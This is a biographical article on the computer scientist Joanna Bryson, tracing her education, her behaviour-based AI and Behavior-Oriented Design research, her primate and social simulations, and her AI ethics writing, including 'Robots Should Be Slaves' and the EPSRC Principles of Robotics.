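# Joanna Bryson: education, research career and public roles

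## Education and first jobs, 1982 to 2001

Joanna Bryson (born 1965) is a computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence (AI), human and animal intelligence, and the ethics and regulation of AI. Since February 2020 she has been Professor of Ethics and Technology at the Hertie School, a private university in Berlin that teaches public policy. She spent well over a decade building software, robots and simulations before ethics became a main part of her work, and her later arguments about responsibility for machines draw on that experience.

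Most of the evidence for Bryson's early years comes from Bryson herself. Three of her CVs are online: Bryson (2002), a version of July 2020, and Bryson (2025). The 2002 CV is the closest to the events and gives the most detail on her early jobs. Library records at Edinburgh and MIT independently confirm her master's and doctoral theses, but she is the only source for the details of her jobs.

### Chicago

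Bryson entered the University of Chicago in 1982 on a National Merit Scholarship, a competitive American award for school leavers, and received a BA in behavioral science in June 1986. Her courses included perception, developmental neuropsychology and ethology (the study of animal behaviour). She lists no computing courses, but she tutored for introductory and graduate classes in the computer science department from September 1983 until a year after she graduated.

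She then programmed for Chicago trading firms. Bryson recalled in *Many paths to academic success* (2016) that the work paid off her debts and let her save for a master's degree. From July 1986 she was the only technical employee in the proprietary trading unit of what she describes as the world's largest options clearing firm (her CVs list her employer as Lawrence I. Schulman & Co. / First Options of Chicago). There she designed, built and ran Arb-Net, a trading program for networked PCs on two exchange floors and in the executive offices. In September 1988 she moved to A M Investors, a futures and options firm of about 70 people, five of them technical. She led the project to automate the work of its exchange-floor staff and delivered a real-time system with a maximum downtime of 20 minutes. The firm dissolved in 1994, but she says its successors kept using the software.

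### Behaviour-based AI

Bryson left the firm in July 1991 and went to the University of Edinburgh, which awarded her an MSc in artificial intelligence in November 1992. While there, she took up behaviour-based AI, an approach that was then a few years old and mostly confined to robotics.

A conventional AI program turned sensor readings into an internal model of the world, reasoned over the model to choose an action, and then carried the action out. Behaviour-based AI dropped the central model. Its agents, such as robots or game characters, consist of many simple modules running at once, each linking some sensing directly to some action. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, had popularised the idea that a mind is made up of many small agencies. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, developed it further with his subsumption architecture.

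In her MIT thesis, *Intelligence by Design* (2001), Bryson explains how subsumption controls a robot. Each module is a finite state machine with a fixed list of states, a fixed output for each state, and fixed rules for how inputs move it from one state to the next. The modules are arranged in layers, each with one goal. A higher layer can read, suppress or replace the signals passing between the modules below it, but it cannot change how those modules work internally. Because the robot stores almost nothing, it never acts on stale information and can respond at once when something changes.

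Action selection is the problem of deciding what an agent with several goals should do next, and it becomes difficult when modules conflict. Bryson illustrates it with Herbert, a robot that fetched cans. When Herbert reached for a can, its arm blocked the camera's view of it, so the searching module took over from the picking-up module and Herbert could never get the can. A timer fixed this by letting the picking-up module briefly switch off all the others, but it resolved only that conflict in that robot. Bryson concluded in the thesis that difficulties with action selection seemed to have limited how complex a task any behaviour-based system could perform.

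### The Reactive Accompanist

For her MSc project, Bryson tried applying subsumption to musical accompaniment instead of a robot. A good folk musician can play chords along to a tune they have never heard. Her program, the Reactive Accompanist, had to work out such chords from a melody played live into a microphone, with no score or rules of harmony. Bryson and her supervisors, Alan Smaill and Geraint Wiggins, wrote up the project in an Edinburgh research paper, *The Reactive Accompanist* (1992). A fire at Edinburgh later made the paper inaccessible, so Bryson posted a draft she still had (Bryson, Smaill and Wiggins, 2005) online.

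The finished program had three layers and six modules. At the bottom, a small neural network turned the sound into weights, one for each note of the Western scale. Above it, a second network turned the note weights into weights for possible chords. The other four modules handled timing. One detected the start of each new note. Another tallied the gaps between note starts, with older tallies fading so that it could follow a change of tempo. A third used the note starts and the tallies to predict the next beat. The last decided when the chord should change, which was difficult because the chord module, on its own, soon settled on the key of the melody and stayed there. The change module therefore ran several copies of the chord module at once, each representing the possibility that a new chord had begun at a particular moment, and passed on the output of the copy that the incoming notes strengthened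 most.

Those moments at first came from the module that detected new notes. When Bryson added the beat predictor, its signal replaced the raw note reports, and the chord changes improved. This is an example of subsumption, in which a later module overrides the input to an earlier one without requiring changes to either the note detector or the module that receives its output.

Bryson and colleagues compared the program's chords with those that several musicians chose for the same Celtic folk tunes, and also asked musicians whether the result sounded reasonable. The program tended to pick the correct chord slightly more than half the time. Its mistakes rarely clashed with the melody, but they sounded odd because the program used only the current notes and the previous chord, and so could not take account of repetition in a tune. Two further layers, for song structure and song type, were meant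 to fix this but were not built. The program worked best with mandolin and penny whistle, less well with recorder, and not at all with singing. With the Scottish small pipes, the constant drone hid the start of each note, and the program played along with the drone until near the end of the piece, when it followed a few of the chord changes.

This evidence is modest, since the paper describes its evaluation as qualitative and subjective. The claim that the program accompanied in real time also needs qualifying. The abstract of Bryson's 1992 dissertation, *The Subsumption Strategy Development of a Music Modelling System*, describes real-time accompaniment as the goal. On her 2005 web page about the project, *The Reactive Accompanist*, she was still looking for a student to make it run in "true real-time", now that computers were fast enough. She also wrote that it was, as far as she knew,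 the first use of subsumption outside mobile robotics. Other researchers later applied the same architecture to music. *A Subsumption Agent for Collaborative Free Improvisation* reports that expert musicians were often prepared to attribute agency to a system that kept very little internal state.

Subsumption had rules for connecting modules but gave little guidance on where to divide them. The project left this question open, and it mattered more for Bryson's career than the chords did. She usually made modules too large and split them when they grew complicated. People kept asking how she had done it, and she says the question helped lead her to her PhD topic. *The reactive accompanist* (Bryson, 1995), a book chapter, contains her first published answer, which was to draw the boundaries according to what the agent has to adapt to. The idea became a key part of Behavior-Oriented Design,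 the method she set out in her doctoral thesis.

### MIT and Edinburgh at the same time

*Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) drew Bryson to MIT, and she wrote in her thesis that reading it convinced her to do a PhD. Brooks argued in the paper that the design of the standard computer had pushed AI towards a model of thought quite unlike anything in biology. By her 2016 account, an application essay and strong letters from her Edinburgh research supervisors got her into MIT.

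From January to August 1993, Bryson worked for Marble Associates, a technology consultancy in Waltham, Massachusetts. The client was NCR, a manufacturer with 30,000 employees, which was rebuilding its software on a large scale. Bryson's team looked after the shared code library and the connections to older databases, and she became technical project lead after three months. She returned to Marble as an intern in the summer of 1994.

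Bryson did the research for her second Edinburgh degree in the middle of her MIT doctorate. Short biographies typically list her degrees by the year she received them. Aarhus University's *Joanna Bryson* page gives Edinburgh degrees in 1992 and 2000 and an MIT doctorate in 2001, and European Forum Alpbach, a conference organisation, published a similar list. The dates are correct, but they make it look as if she finished at Edinburgh before starting at MIT.

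None of the three CVs has a starting date for the PhD, but Bryson (2006) recalled in *The attentional spotlight* that she worked on MIT's humanoid robot Cog from 1993 to 1995, and her 2002 CV lists a talk in Dublin in March 1994 about what was happening at MIT. From September 1994 she was a teaching assistant there for three terms, on the introductory programming course and Patrick Winston's AI course. She then returned to Scotland without leaving the doctoral programme. On her web page of February 1997, Bryson (1997) described herself as an MIT doctoral candidate who was "currently in Edinburgh". She did the research for the MPhil, a research degree in psychology, between 1996 and 1998, but postponed the oral examination for convenience, so the degree is dated January 2000.

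| Dates | Work or study | Standing at MIT |
|---|---|---|
| To November 1992 | MSc in AI, Edinburgh | None |
| January–August 1993 | Marble Associates, Waltham | None yet, or just starting |
| 1993–1995 | Cog project; teaching assistant from September 1994 | Doctoral student |
| April–December 1995 | LEGO Futura, Boston | Doctoral student |
| 1996–1998 | MPhil research, Edinburgh; part-time psychology lecturer to December 1997 | Doctoral candidate, under Gill Pratt in February 1997 |
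| February–December 1998 | LEGO, Billund, Denmark | Doctoral candidate |
| January 1999–March 2000 | Research assistant on tutoring dialogue, Edinburgh | Doctoral candidate, under Lynn Andrea Stein by November 1999 |
| January 2000 | MPhil in psychology, Edinburgh | Doctoral candidate |
| June 2001 | PhD in computer science, MIT | Doctorate complete |

Bryson was an MIT candidate in late 1999, but where she was living is less clear. On her page from that November, Bryson (1999) wrote both that she was in Edinburgh and that she was back at the AI Lab, probably because she had updated only some of the lines.

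The overlapping MPhil and MIT doctorate share a subject. The title of the MPhil dissertation refers to the "sequential and hierarchical organization of behaviour" and to action selection. The robot experiments in the MIT thesis used a Nomad, a wheeled research robot, at Edinburgh. It makes more sense to see the MPhil as part of the doctoral research than as a stage before it.

### The people she worked under

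According to a biography on the events site EU Agenda, Bryson worked at MIT with Brooks, then Pratt and finally Stein. Bryson wrote that Brooks and subsumption had changed her life. She also recalled that he supervised "with a very light touch". Pratt was her supervisor by early 1997, when she was associated with MIT's Leg Lab. He later read and commented on her thesis. She thanks him for his support but does not credit him with a particular idea.

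Stein had run the Cog project with Brooks, and it was on Cog that Bryson began to think about specialised learning, meaning separate kinds of learning for separate modules. Stein saw the thesis through. Bryson names her as its biggest contributor apart from herself, for ideas and for money as well as for patience, and MIT Libraries' record of *Intelligence by design* confirms her as the adviser. (The same record has the degree as an Sc.D.; the title page has Doctor of Philosophy.)

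At Edinburgh, Brendan McGonigle ran the Intelligent Systems Laboratory, which Bryson summed up on her MIT web page of September 2002 as "children, monkeys and robots!" People there studied how living things put actions in order, while she tried to make a robot do it. In 1997 she and McGonigle presented a paper on designing agents with object-oriented programming, a standard way of dividing software into self-contained parts.

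On her 1997 web page, Bryson wrote that a decade after the invention of behaviour-based AI, few of its robots did much more than navigate, avoid obstacles and chase things they could see. She argued that they could hardly learn without internal representations, that subsumption fixed their goals too rigidly, and that they lacked the short-term memory needed to complete complicated tasks. She also considered them too hard to program, and wanted to use her experience of consulting and teaching outside the university to develop a method that other people could follow. The page links to a paper on the ethics of AI that she had written with Phil Kime, which appeared in 1998.

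### LEGO and the tutoring project

Bryson worked at the toy company LEGO twice, once before and once after her Edinburgh research. In 1995 she worked for LEGO Futura, a Boston unit that developed ideas for toys using new technology. She writes in her 2020 and 2025 CVs that she focused on how children might program the robot kit that became Mindstorms, LEGO's line of programmable robots. She did not mention the kit in 2002, and it is unclear how much of her work reached the product. She left LEGO Futura to study in Europe.

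In February 1998 Bryson joined Special Project Unit Darwin at LEGO's headquarters in Billund. The job was to design the control system for virtual reality characters that had to respond to a child in real time. She worked with Kristinn Thórisson, who had already built his own agent architecture, Ymir. She later wrote that she had worked more closely with him than with anyone else in AI. They built characters for an adventure story set in a castle and published the design as "Dragons, Bats & Evil Knights" in the journal *Virtual Reality*. LEGO closed its Boston and Billund units in late 1998.

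In January 1999 Bryson became a research assistant at Edinburgh's Human Communication Research Centre. The university created the post to help Johanna Moore, who worked on automated planning and tutoring, move her research to Edinburgh. In the later CVs Bryson also names the linguist Mark Steedman. From May she did her own research on software that tutors students in conversation. Such a program has an action-selection problem much like a robot's, since it may have a lesson planned but must be ready to drop it when the student says something unexpected.

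She used both jobs in her thesis as examples of what her method could do for industry, although she worked out the tutoring system only on paper. Her publications page for 2001 gives 30 April as the date of her thesis defense, and she received the PhD that June.

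## The doctoral thesis and research on natural intelligence at Harvard and Bath

Bryson begins *Intelligence by Design* (2001) by claiming that all intelligence depends on search. An agent choosing its next action is searching through the things it could do. There are far too many of these to check with limited time and memory, so the search will probably fail unless something has already tilted it towards good answers, which Bryson calls "bias". She argues that in artificial agents this bias comes mainly from engineering, and concludes that AI is a form of software engineering.

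Bryson argued that neither machine learning nor automated planning would ever be enough on its own for an agent with conflicting goals. She did not reject either method, and nearly all the programs in the thesis learn something. She cites David Chapman's proof that general-purpose planning is intractable and David Wolpert's proof that learning needs built-in structure to succeed. She also judged that, for the AI of 2001, designing by hand was on average still more useful than either. Systems trained on very large amounts of data have since overtaken that judgement.

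### Modules, plans and a hungry monkey

Behavior-Oriented Design (BOD) separates how an agent does things from when it does them. The modules cover how, and Bryson writes each one as a software object that holds both the code for an ability and the memory it needs. Subsumption modules stored almost nothing, but she thought sensing alone rarely gives an agent enough information. Recognising a face, for instance, depends on having seen faces before. She therefore divides an agent into modules according to what it has to remember.

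Her tutorial example is an imaginary robot monkey. Its screeching module stores whether the monkey is screeching and how far through the screech it is. The monkey should screech differently at friends and strangers, but she puts its memory for faces in a separate module because other abilities will need it too.

A POSH (Parallel-rooted, Ordered, Slip-stack Hierarchical) plan determines when the agent performs each action. It has three kinds of element. An action pattern is a fixed sequence of actions. A competence is a small set of steps, usually three to seven, for reaching one goal when the order can't be fixed in advance. Each step is a triple (π, ρ, α), where π is a priority, ρ is a yes-or-no test of what the agent perceives, and α is an action. On each cycle, the program runs the highest-priority step whose test is true. The drive collection, at the root of the plan, ranks the agent's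 main concerns in the same way but never finishes.

The monkey has four drives, in order of priority: to be polite if it is at a party and has social obligations, to eat a banana if it is hungry, to make friends comfortable if any are around, and to wait. Eating a banana is a competence with four steps: stop if full, eat if holding a peeled banana, peel if holding an unpeeled one, and otherwise get a banana.

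| What the monkey perceives | What it does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger, empty hands, no obligations | Gets a banana | Hunger is the highest drive that applies, and no higher step of the eating plan can run |
| An unpeeled banana in its hand | Peels it | Peeling ranks above getting another |
| A neighbour who needs something passed along | Passes it | Politeness ranks above hunger; the program keeps its place in the eating plan |
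| No more obligations, a peeled banana in its hand | Eats it | Eating is now the highest step that can run |
| A full stomach, friends nearby | Looks after its friends | The eating plan has reached its goal, and hunger no longer applies |

If a friend had handed the monkey a peeled banana at the start, it would have gone straight to eating. A fixed sequence could not do this. A loose collection of rules could, but rules such as "if you have a banana, peel it" and "if you have a banana, pass it to the right" would conflict, and the programmer would have to add exceptions to old rules whenever they added a new one. In a POSH plan, a rule applies only within its own part of the plan, so most of these exceptions are unnecessary. "Get a banana" needs no test, since it runs only when nothing above it in the plan can.

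The "slip-stack" saves time because the program has to examine only the drive collection and at most one other element on each cycle. When one element of the plan starts another, the program drops the first instead of keeping a list of unfinished elements. When the new element ends, the program returns to the top of that drive and chooses again, which gives the agent a chance to detect that its situation has changed.

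### Building and simplifying

The designer starts with a rough specification: what the agent is for, what it will probably do and in what order, what it must remember, and how its drives rank. The designer then builds one piece, tests it, revises the specification and chooses the next piece. Bryson expected the first specification to be wrong, and much of her advice is about how to recognise this.

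The general rule is to prefer a single action to a sequence, and a sequence to a competence. "Get a banana" can stay a single action, including the trip to the kitchen, until the monkey also has to fetch a glass of water. Then it makes sense to split off the trip so that both plans can use it. A competence with more than about seven steps probably mixes two solutions to the same problem. If a step has a long list of tests, some module should probably handle more of the perception.

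BOD addressed most of the complaints about behaviour-based AI that Bryson had published on her web page in 1997. Modules could remember and learn. The plan could keep an agent on a long task, while the drive collection checked for emergencies. Programmers also had a readable list of priorities instead of a web of modules suppressing one another. Bryson argues, without offering measurements, that the difficulty of control grows exponentially if each new module has to be coordinated with all the others, but only linearly with an explicit plan.

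BOD still left a great deal to the designer, who had to choose the modules, rank the drives and write the tests. One of Bryson's own experiments shows how much work this could take. To compare methods of action selection, Toby Tyrrell had built a simulated savannah where a rodent with poor senses has to find food, keep warm, avoid predators and mate as often as possible. Bryson's POSH plan did significantly better than any method Tyrrell had tried. But she had to set how sure the rodent should be of a predator before running away, balancing the risk of being eaten against lost chances to mate. She tried random thresholds on a large number of rodents, took the best 12 and ran them through 600 lifetimes to see which did consistently well. Bryson remarks that the developer, rather than the agent, was doing the learning here.

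She also acknowledged that the evidence for BOD as a method was limited. Nobody can prove mathematically that a method is easy to use, and a fair trial would need many programmers trained in different methods, which is too much for a doctorate. She looked instead at the history of agent design. Several rival schools, including some that had first opposed ordered plans, had ended up using modules, structured plans and a way of watching for unexpected events. This is decent circumstantial evidence for those three features, but weaker evidence for the particular way BOD combines them.

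Others later used the recipe. Bryson's web page *Designing Intelligent Systems* lists work on robots and on characters for the video games Unreal Tournament and StarCraft, and a 2011 pilot study with human subjects on how to compare the usability of such methods.

### From the thesis to Harvard

Bryson's main personal reason for developing BOD was to build psychologically plausible agents quickly and reliably, so that researchers could use them to test theories of how minds work. Two chapters of the thesis apply this approach to primates. For one, she worked with Jessica Flack of Emory University to simulate a colony of primates that sometimes wanted to groom each other and sometimes wanted to be alone. The work was at an early stage. The simulated animals could not yet notice when their company was unwelcome, and Bryson had no quantitative results. The other chapter, on transitive inference,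 led to a journal article.

Transitive inference means working out that A beats C from the facts that A beats B and B beats C. Bryson continued studying it as a postdoctoral fellow in Marc Hauser's Primate Cognitive Neuroscience Laboratory at Harvard from October 2001 to September 2002. According to her 2020 CV, a US National Science Foundation grant of $79,215 paid for her, as the only research assistant, to apply ideas about primate learning to safe learning in software. By the end of August 2002, she and Jonathan Leong had a draft of *Primate Errors in Transitive Inference* (Bryson and Leong, 2002), which gave the laboratory's address. The final version came out online in 2006 and in print in 2007.

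### Why monkeys make mistakes

In the standard task, an experimenter shows the animal two coloured boxes at a time and rewards it for choosing the right one. The boxes can be labelled A to E, with A the best. The animal trains only on neighbouring pairs (A and B, B and C, and so on) and then sees B and D together for the first time. The experiment needs at least five boxes because choosing A is always rewarded in training and choosing E never is, so any pair that includes either is too easy. Monkeys, young children, rats and pigeons usually choose B. The range of species makes it doubtful that they all reason about the choice.

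In the 1970s, Brendan McGonigle, in whose Edinburgh laboratory Bryson later worked, and his colleague Chalmers showed trained squirrel monkeys three boxes at once. The monkeys picked the best box 78% of the time, the middle one 22% and the worst 1%. This was strange because an animal that knew the whole order should choose the best box every time.

In 1988 Harris, a doctoral student at Edinburgh, suggested that the monkeys had ranked a set of rules, such as "if A is there, take it" and "if E is there, avoid it", rather than the boxes themselves. With two boxes, avoiding one means taking the other, but with three it leaves two, and the monkey picks between them at random. This predicts 75%, 25% and 0%, which is very close to the monkeys' actual choices. But Harris's model described only monkeys that had finished training, and did not explain how monkeys learned the rules or why some never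 did.

Bryson and Leong (2006), in *Primate errors in transitive 'inference'*, added the learning. Their simulated monkey has two tiers of weights. The first tier determines which box catches its attention, and the second determines whether it selects or avoids that box. After each trial both tiers change by the same rule. Let X be the option the monkey acted on and Y an alternative, with weights w(X) and w(Y):

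- If the choice was right and w(X) − w(Y) < τ, add δ to w(X).
- If the choice was wrong, add δ to w(Y).

The program then rescales each set of weights to sum to 1. The number τ is a margin beyond which the monkey expects to be right and so learns nothing more from success, and δ is the size of each adjustment.

As a comparison, they first ran a one-tier version, which ranked the boxes directly. With a small enough τ it always learned the order, usually making its last mistake by the hundredth trial, and it was perfect on three boxes, which made it a poor model of a monkey. The two-tier version was much worse at the task. When the training pairs came in random order, only 56 of 288 simulated monkeys learned them all. In a typical failure, "avoid C" and "select D" competed for first place, although both rules give the wrong answer when C and D appear together.

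Real monkeys practise one pair until they have learned it, then move to the next, and only later see the pairs mixed. When trained on a similar schedule, 254 of the 288 simulated monkeys succeeded, compared with five of seven real ones. Bryson and Leong found no significant difference between these success rates, but with only seven real monkeys, they could have detected only a very large one. The kinds of mistake are better evidence for the model. The simulated monkeys that failed confused boxes in the middle of the order, and one of the real monkeys, Roger, had the same trouble with the third and fourth boxes. The need for careful training also resulted from the model's two-tier structure, without the modellers building it in.

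The fit is not perfect even for the original animals. In a separate comparison with Mark Wood, a doctoral student at Bath, they found that two of five monkeys matched a different rule-learning system, ACT-R, better than they matched Harris's full ranking of rules. Later evidence is also hard to explain with theories based on reward alone. In *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017) gave macaques long practice on only the last pair of a seven-item list. If reward alone guided their choices, the repeated rewards for the sixth item should have made it too attractive afterwards, but the monkeys still learned the list and came to expect new items to beat the sixth item. Jensen and colleagues concluded that the monkeys had a representation of the task that was not tied to particular pictures. The result does not directly refute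 Bryson and Leong's model, because that model ranks rules rather than items, but the model also lacks such a general representation.

The model predicts that a monkey using an "avoid" rule will look at the box it is avoiding just before it reaches for another, a prediction that would be fairly easy to check.

### Bath and the visiting posts

Bryson moved to the University of Bath as a lecturer in October 2002. She became a Reader, a senior rank below professor, in September 2010, went part-time in September 2016 and left in January 2020. By her own account she founded the computer science department's AI research group, and she led it from 2011 to 2015. She called her circle Artificial Models of Natural Intelligence, which also describes most of her work at the time. Her students and assistants worked on game characters, emotions, robot grasping, gene networks and monkeys.

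While working at Bath, she also held posts elsewhere that moved her towards the social sciences. From August 2007 to August 2009 she was a fellow at the Konrad Lorenz Institute near Vienna, where she studied what limits the evolution of culture. Over nearly the same period she was a visiting fellow at Nottingham's Methods and Data Institute, where she took courses on quantitative social science and lectured on agent-based models (simulations in which many individuals follow simple rules). In 2010 she helped the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse at Oxford with a European project on explaining religion. From 2011 to 2013 she was a visiting fellow at Mannheim's centre for social research.

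### Despotic and egalitarian monkeys

Macaques are useful for studying social life because the 20 or so species are closely related but behave very differently. Among rhesus macaques, fights are rare but vicious, and the loser hardly ever hits back. Crested macaques fight more often but less seriously, and the victim usually protests. In the most conciliatory species, even unrelated animals make up after about half their fights. Primatologists call the two extremes despotic and egalitarian.

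The primatologist Charlotte Hemelrijk had offered an explanation in a simulation called DomWorld. It usually has eight agents, four male and four female, which only wait, move about and contest dominance. An agent that strays too far from the others moves back towards them. If two come too close, they compete, and one chases the other off. The result changes both agents' dominance values. In the despotic version, these changes are much larger, to represent fiercer aggression, and this leads to differences in the structure of the whole group.

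Bryson, Ando and Lehmann tested this explanation in *Agent-based modelling as scientific method* (2007). Yasushi Ando had been a master's student at Bath, and Hagen Lehmann was doing his doctorate there. Bryson and Lehmann used Bernard Thierry's classification of macaque societies and had visited him in Strasbourg in 2005. The University of Bath's record of the paper links it to Bryson's research council project on action selection, which ran from 2005 to 2008.

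The team rebuilt DomWorld, an influential model, worked out what each part of it would correspond to in a real monkey, and compared its implications with what primatologists had observed. They found significant discrepancies between the simulation and macaques, but its other results held up, and they were able to extend it to deal with the problems. *Computer agents* (2007), a news item about research in the same journal issue, describes artificial agents overturning primatologists' theories of despotic and egalitarian groups. This goes further than the findings of Bryson and colleagues, which concerned one model and one group of monkeys.

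Bryson and her colleagues also used the case to explain what such a model can prove. If simple agents produce the same pattern as real animals, the agents' rules are enough to produce it, but the animals may use different rules, because many other programs could give the same result. They therefore ask that a model match real behaviour statistically and that every ability of the agents have a plausible counterpart in the animal. For example, a model of how animals came to understand each other's minds would assume what it was supposed to explain if its agents could read one another's internal states perfectly.

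### Punishing the generous

Bryson next used simulation to study people. In a public goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally, so the group earns the most if everyone gives, but each player earns more by keeping their money. Some versions let players pay to reduce another player's earnings. Most of this punishment falls on those who give little, but some players punish those who give a lot. This is called antisocial punishment, and it is much more common in some places than in others.

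The economist Benedikt Herrmann had helped document this around the world. He and Bryson won a US Air Force grant of about $289,000 to study the cultural differences in 2010 and 2011. The grant paid for researchers including Karolina Sylwester, who worked on experiments with people, and Simon Powers, who worked on models. Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson reviewed the possible explanations in *Homo homini lupus?* (2013).

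Powers, Daniel Taylor and Bryson studied the evolution of punishment in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (2012). Many earlier models had shown punishment and cooperation evolving together, but they let players punish only free riders. Powers and colleagues let free riders punish cooperators as well, and varied the size of groups and how often they broke up and mixed. Under a range of these conditions, antisocial punishment could stop cooperation from evolving. The simulation showed that a popular explanation of human cooperation had depended on leaving out people who punish cooperators, though it cannot explain why a particular person in a particular city does so.

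### Inequality and polarisation

*Polarization under rising inequality and economic decline* (2020), which Bryson wrote with Alexander Stewart and the political scientist Nolan McCarty, presents a mathematical model in which people choose whether to interact with members of their own group or with outsiders. Interacting with outsiders brings greater benefits on average but is more likely to fail. Well-off people can take that risk, but a single failure may be disastrous for people who are barely getting by, so it can make sense for them to stick with the safer in-group despite the smaller benefits.

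As the economy declines or inequality grows, more people in the model face this second situation. They imitate whoever is doing well, and withdrawal into the in-group spreads. This withdrawal can persist after the economy recovers, which suggests that preventing polarisation may be easier than undoing it.

The model's main assumption is that political polarisation resembles a choice of whom to deal with, which leaves out parties, the media and most of what people argue about in politics. The model gives a coherent reason why hard times might divide a society even if everyone acts rationally. To find out whether this has happened in a particular country, researchers would still need to show that the people who became economically insecure were the ones who later withdrew from outsiders.

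## The move into AI ethics at MIT, Bath and Princeton

Bryson traces her interest in the ethics of AI to people's reactions to Cog, the humanoid robot at MIT. She told the podcaster Eric Molinsky, in *The Robot Uprising*, that the robot was then an armless torso and a head, with four cameras for eyes, and that its software did not work. Passers-by still told her that it would be unethical to unplug it. When she answered that it was not plugged in, they said it would be unethical to unplug it if she did plug it in.

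### "Just Another Artifact"

Bryson's first paper on the subject, *Just Another Artifact* (1998), written with Kime, opens with two discussions of machines taking over. In a 1994 lecture at MIT, the computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within 30 years and the end of the human era soon afterwards. At a 1995 workshop at Tufts University, participants discussed how intelligent machines would inevitably decide that humanity was not worth supporting, and someone described Rodney Brooks as "conservative" for suggesting that this might not happen. Bryson and Kime write that disagreements with Brooks and with Anne Foerst, a theologian who also worked on Cog, motivated the paper. Cog, which the paper does not mention, was probably one reason Bryson took up the subject, but in 1998 she was at least as worried about predictions that machines would take over.

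The paper gives the same explanation for the fears and the sympathy. Ethics holds a society together, and people must mostly enforce it on themselves, because no society has the resources to police everyone. People feel obliged to those they identify with, starting with their families. They also tend to think that language, mathematics and reasoning make them human, since these set them apart from other animals. So when a machine shows one of these abilities, people identify with it too much. They may then fear it as a rival with ambitions of its own, or value it too highly relative to human beings.

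Bryson and Kime reply that having one human ability does not imply having the others. A chess program can beat most people without representing power or human society, whereas the human desire for power is a product of evolution. They conclude that AI, like factories, weapons and political systems, is dangerous because the people who control it may be careless or malicious. People may owe an AI system the kind of respect they owe a library or a painting, but less protection, because they can copy software and restore it from a backup. The remedy they propose is experience with AI. For example, schoolchildren might build AI "portraits" of themselves and learn that the portraits are not friends.

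This argument is stronger on responsibility than on safety. It shows that an intelligent machine need not want power, but Bryson and Kime accept that a programmer could build one that prefers actions that bring it more resources. They also discuss the internet worm of the 1980s, which disabled computers because of a programming mistake. The programmer is to blame in such cases, but that does not make the program any easier to stop. The two later rewrote the paper for a leading AI conference, and *Just an Artifact* (2011) kept the central claim that exaggerated hopes and fears come from confusion about ethics and identity.

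### "Robots Should Be Slaves"

The 1998 paper attracted little notice, as did a partly humorous paper in 2000 that proposed a league of programmers against exploiting people's empathy. For her third attempt, a talk at an Oxford workshop on artificial companions in October 2007, Bryson chose a title that nobody would overlook. In the resulting book chapter, *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) explains that by "slaves" she means "servants you own", not people you own. She argues that servants are useful as long as nobody is dehumanised, that a robot can be a servant without being a person, that it is right for people to own robots, and that it would be wrong to let owners think their robots are persons.

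The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued for granting the rights of an agent to anything best understood as acting on intentions, because wrongly dismissing a sentient being would be terrible. Bryson sympathised with this, but thought it overlooked the harm of granting rights too freely. People have limited time for social relationships, and a robot that forgets their embarrassments and can be switched off may tempt them away from other people, though she allows that some isolated people might benefit. Institutions can also use machines to avoid responsibility. Her everyday example is an unstaffed railway station, which works well until a train fails to stop at six on a Sunday morning and nobody is there to find the passengers a taxi to the airport. She was more worried about military robots, and about researchers who suggested that such robots might make ethical decisions themselves.

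Bryson places the main duty on robot builders, who she says should make robots to which owners have no obligations. The robots should have mass-produced bodies and memories continuously backed up off-site over a network, so that nobody would hesitate between saving a person and saving a robot from a fire. Builders should avoid a human shape if they can, and give owners access to the program as well as the friendly interface. A robot might usefully detect and report that someone is damaging it, but she sees no reason to make it suffer to do so. Because her conclusion is about what people ought to build, she does not need to prove that a suffering machine is impossible.

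Because of the title, many readers still took Bryson to mean that robots could be like people and that owners should treat them badly. Gregory Hampton, who teaches literature at Howard University, made a different objection in the same podcast episode. He compared the claim that robots are not human with what defenders of slavery in the United States once said about the people they enslaved. Even if robots never become conscious, he argued, people who treat something as a slave will pick up some of the habits of slave owners.

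In the blog post *clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) conceded the point about the word "slave". She had assumed everyone agrees that humans cannot be slaves, so she thought her earlier title would make it obvious that robots are not human. She had since realised that nobody can use the word without invoking its human history, and had dropped the line from her talks. In 2021 she added that "master" and "slave" had been common terms in electrical engineering, where they were now being reconsidered. None of this answers Hampton's worry about habits, but Bryson's advice against humanlike robots answers part of it, since giving orders to a machine that looks and sounds like a machine is less like giving orders to a person.

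### The disagreement with David Gunkel

Bryson wrote in the 2015 post that she still alluded to the chapter partly because David Gunkel kept bringing it up. Gunkel is a philosopher of technology who takes the possibility of robot rights seriously. He and Bryson were neighbours in Chicago in 1986, and in 2008 he asked for her opinion of a chapter he was writing on AI ethics. "I hated it," Bryson recalls on her Bath home page, but they later collaborated for some years and, with Steve Torrance, edited the papers of a 2012 symposium on the moral standing of machines.

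Philosophers usually ask whether a being has some property, such as the ability to suffer, before deciding what others owe it. In *The Machine Question* (2012) and *Robot Rights* (2018), Gunkel objects that philosophers have never agreed on the right property or on how to detect it in another mind, and that people have often used such tests to exclude others. He suggests that moral standing may instead arise from how people encounter and respond to another being. On this view, people should not decide in advance that all robots are tools, even if today's robots are not conscious.

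Bryson does not think science alone can determine who deserves moral standing. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018), she argues that people create both AI and systems of ethics, so they can choose whether a machine becomes an object of moral concern. She recommends building machines that have no claim to such concern, because changing a machine's design is easier than overhauling human ethics.

Their disagreement thus depends partly on how much control designers have. If society can keep manufacturers from making robots that seem to need care, few people will face Gunkel's question. If manufacturers sell such robots anyway and owners become attached to them, Bryson can blame the companies, but she still has to tell the owners that their feelings don't show what they owe the machine. Gunkel thinks those relationships deserve moral weight, but then a company could create moral claims on its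 customers by designing an appealing enough product, which is what Bryson wants to prevent.

### The Principles of Robotics

In September 2010, two British research councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), invited experts from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science to a retreat on robotics. Bryson (2016) writes in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the organisers feared the public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The organisers did not ask for a document, but the academics wanted something to show for their time and spent much of the last day writing one.

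EPSRC published the resulting Principles of Robotics on its website in 2011, and *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) reprinted them in a journal. The 14 authors included the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, the lawyer Lilian Edwards and the roboticist Alan Winfield. They wrote each rule in a semi-legal version and a simpler one, and added seven broader messages to roboticists, including a promise to contact journalists about mistaken reports.
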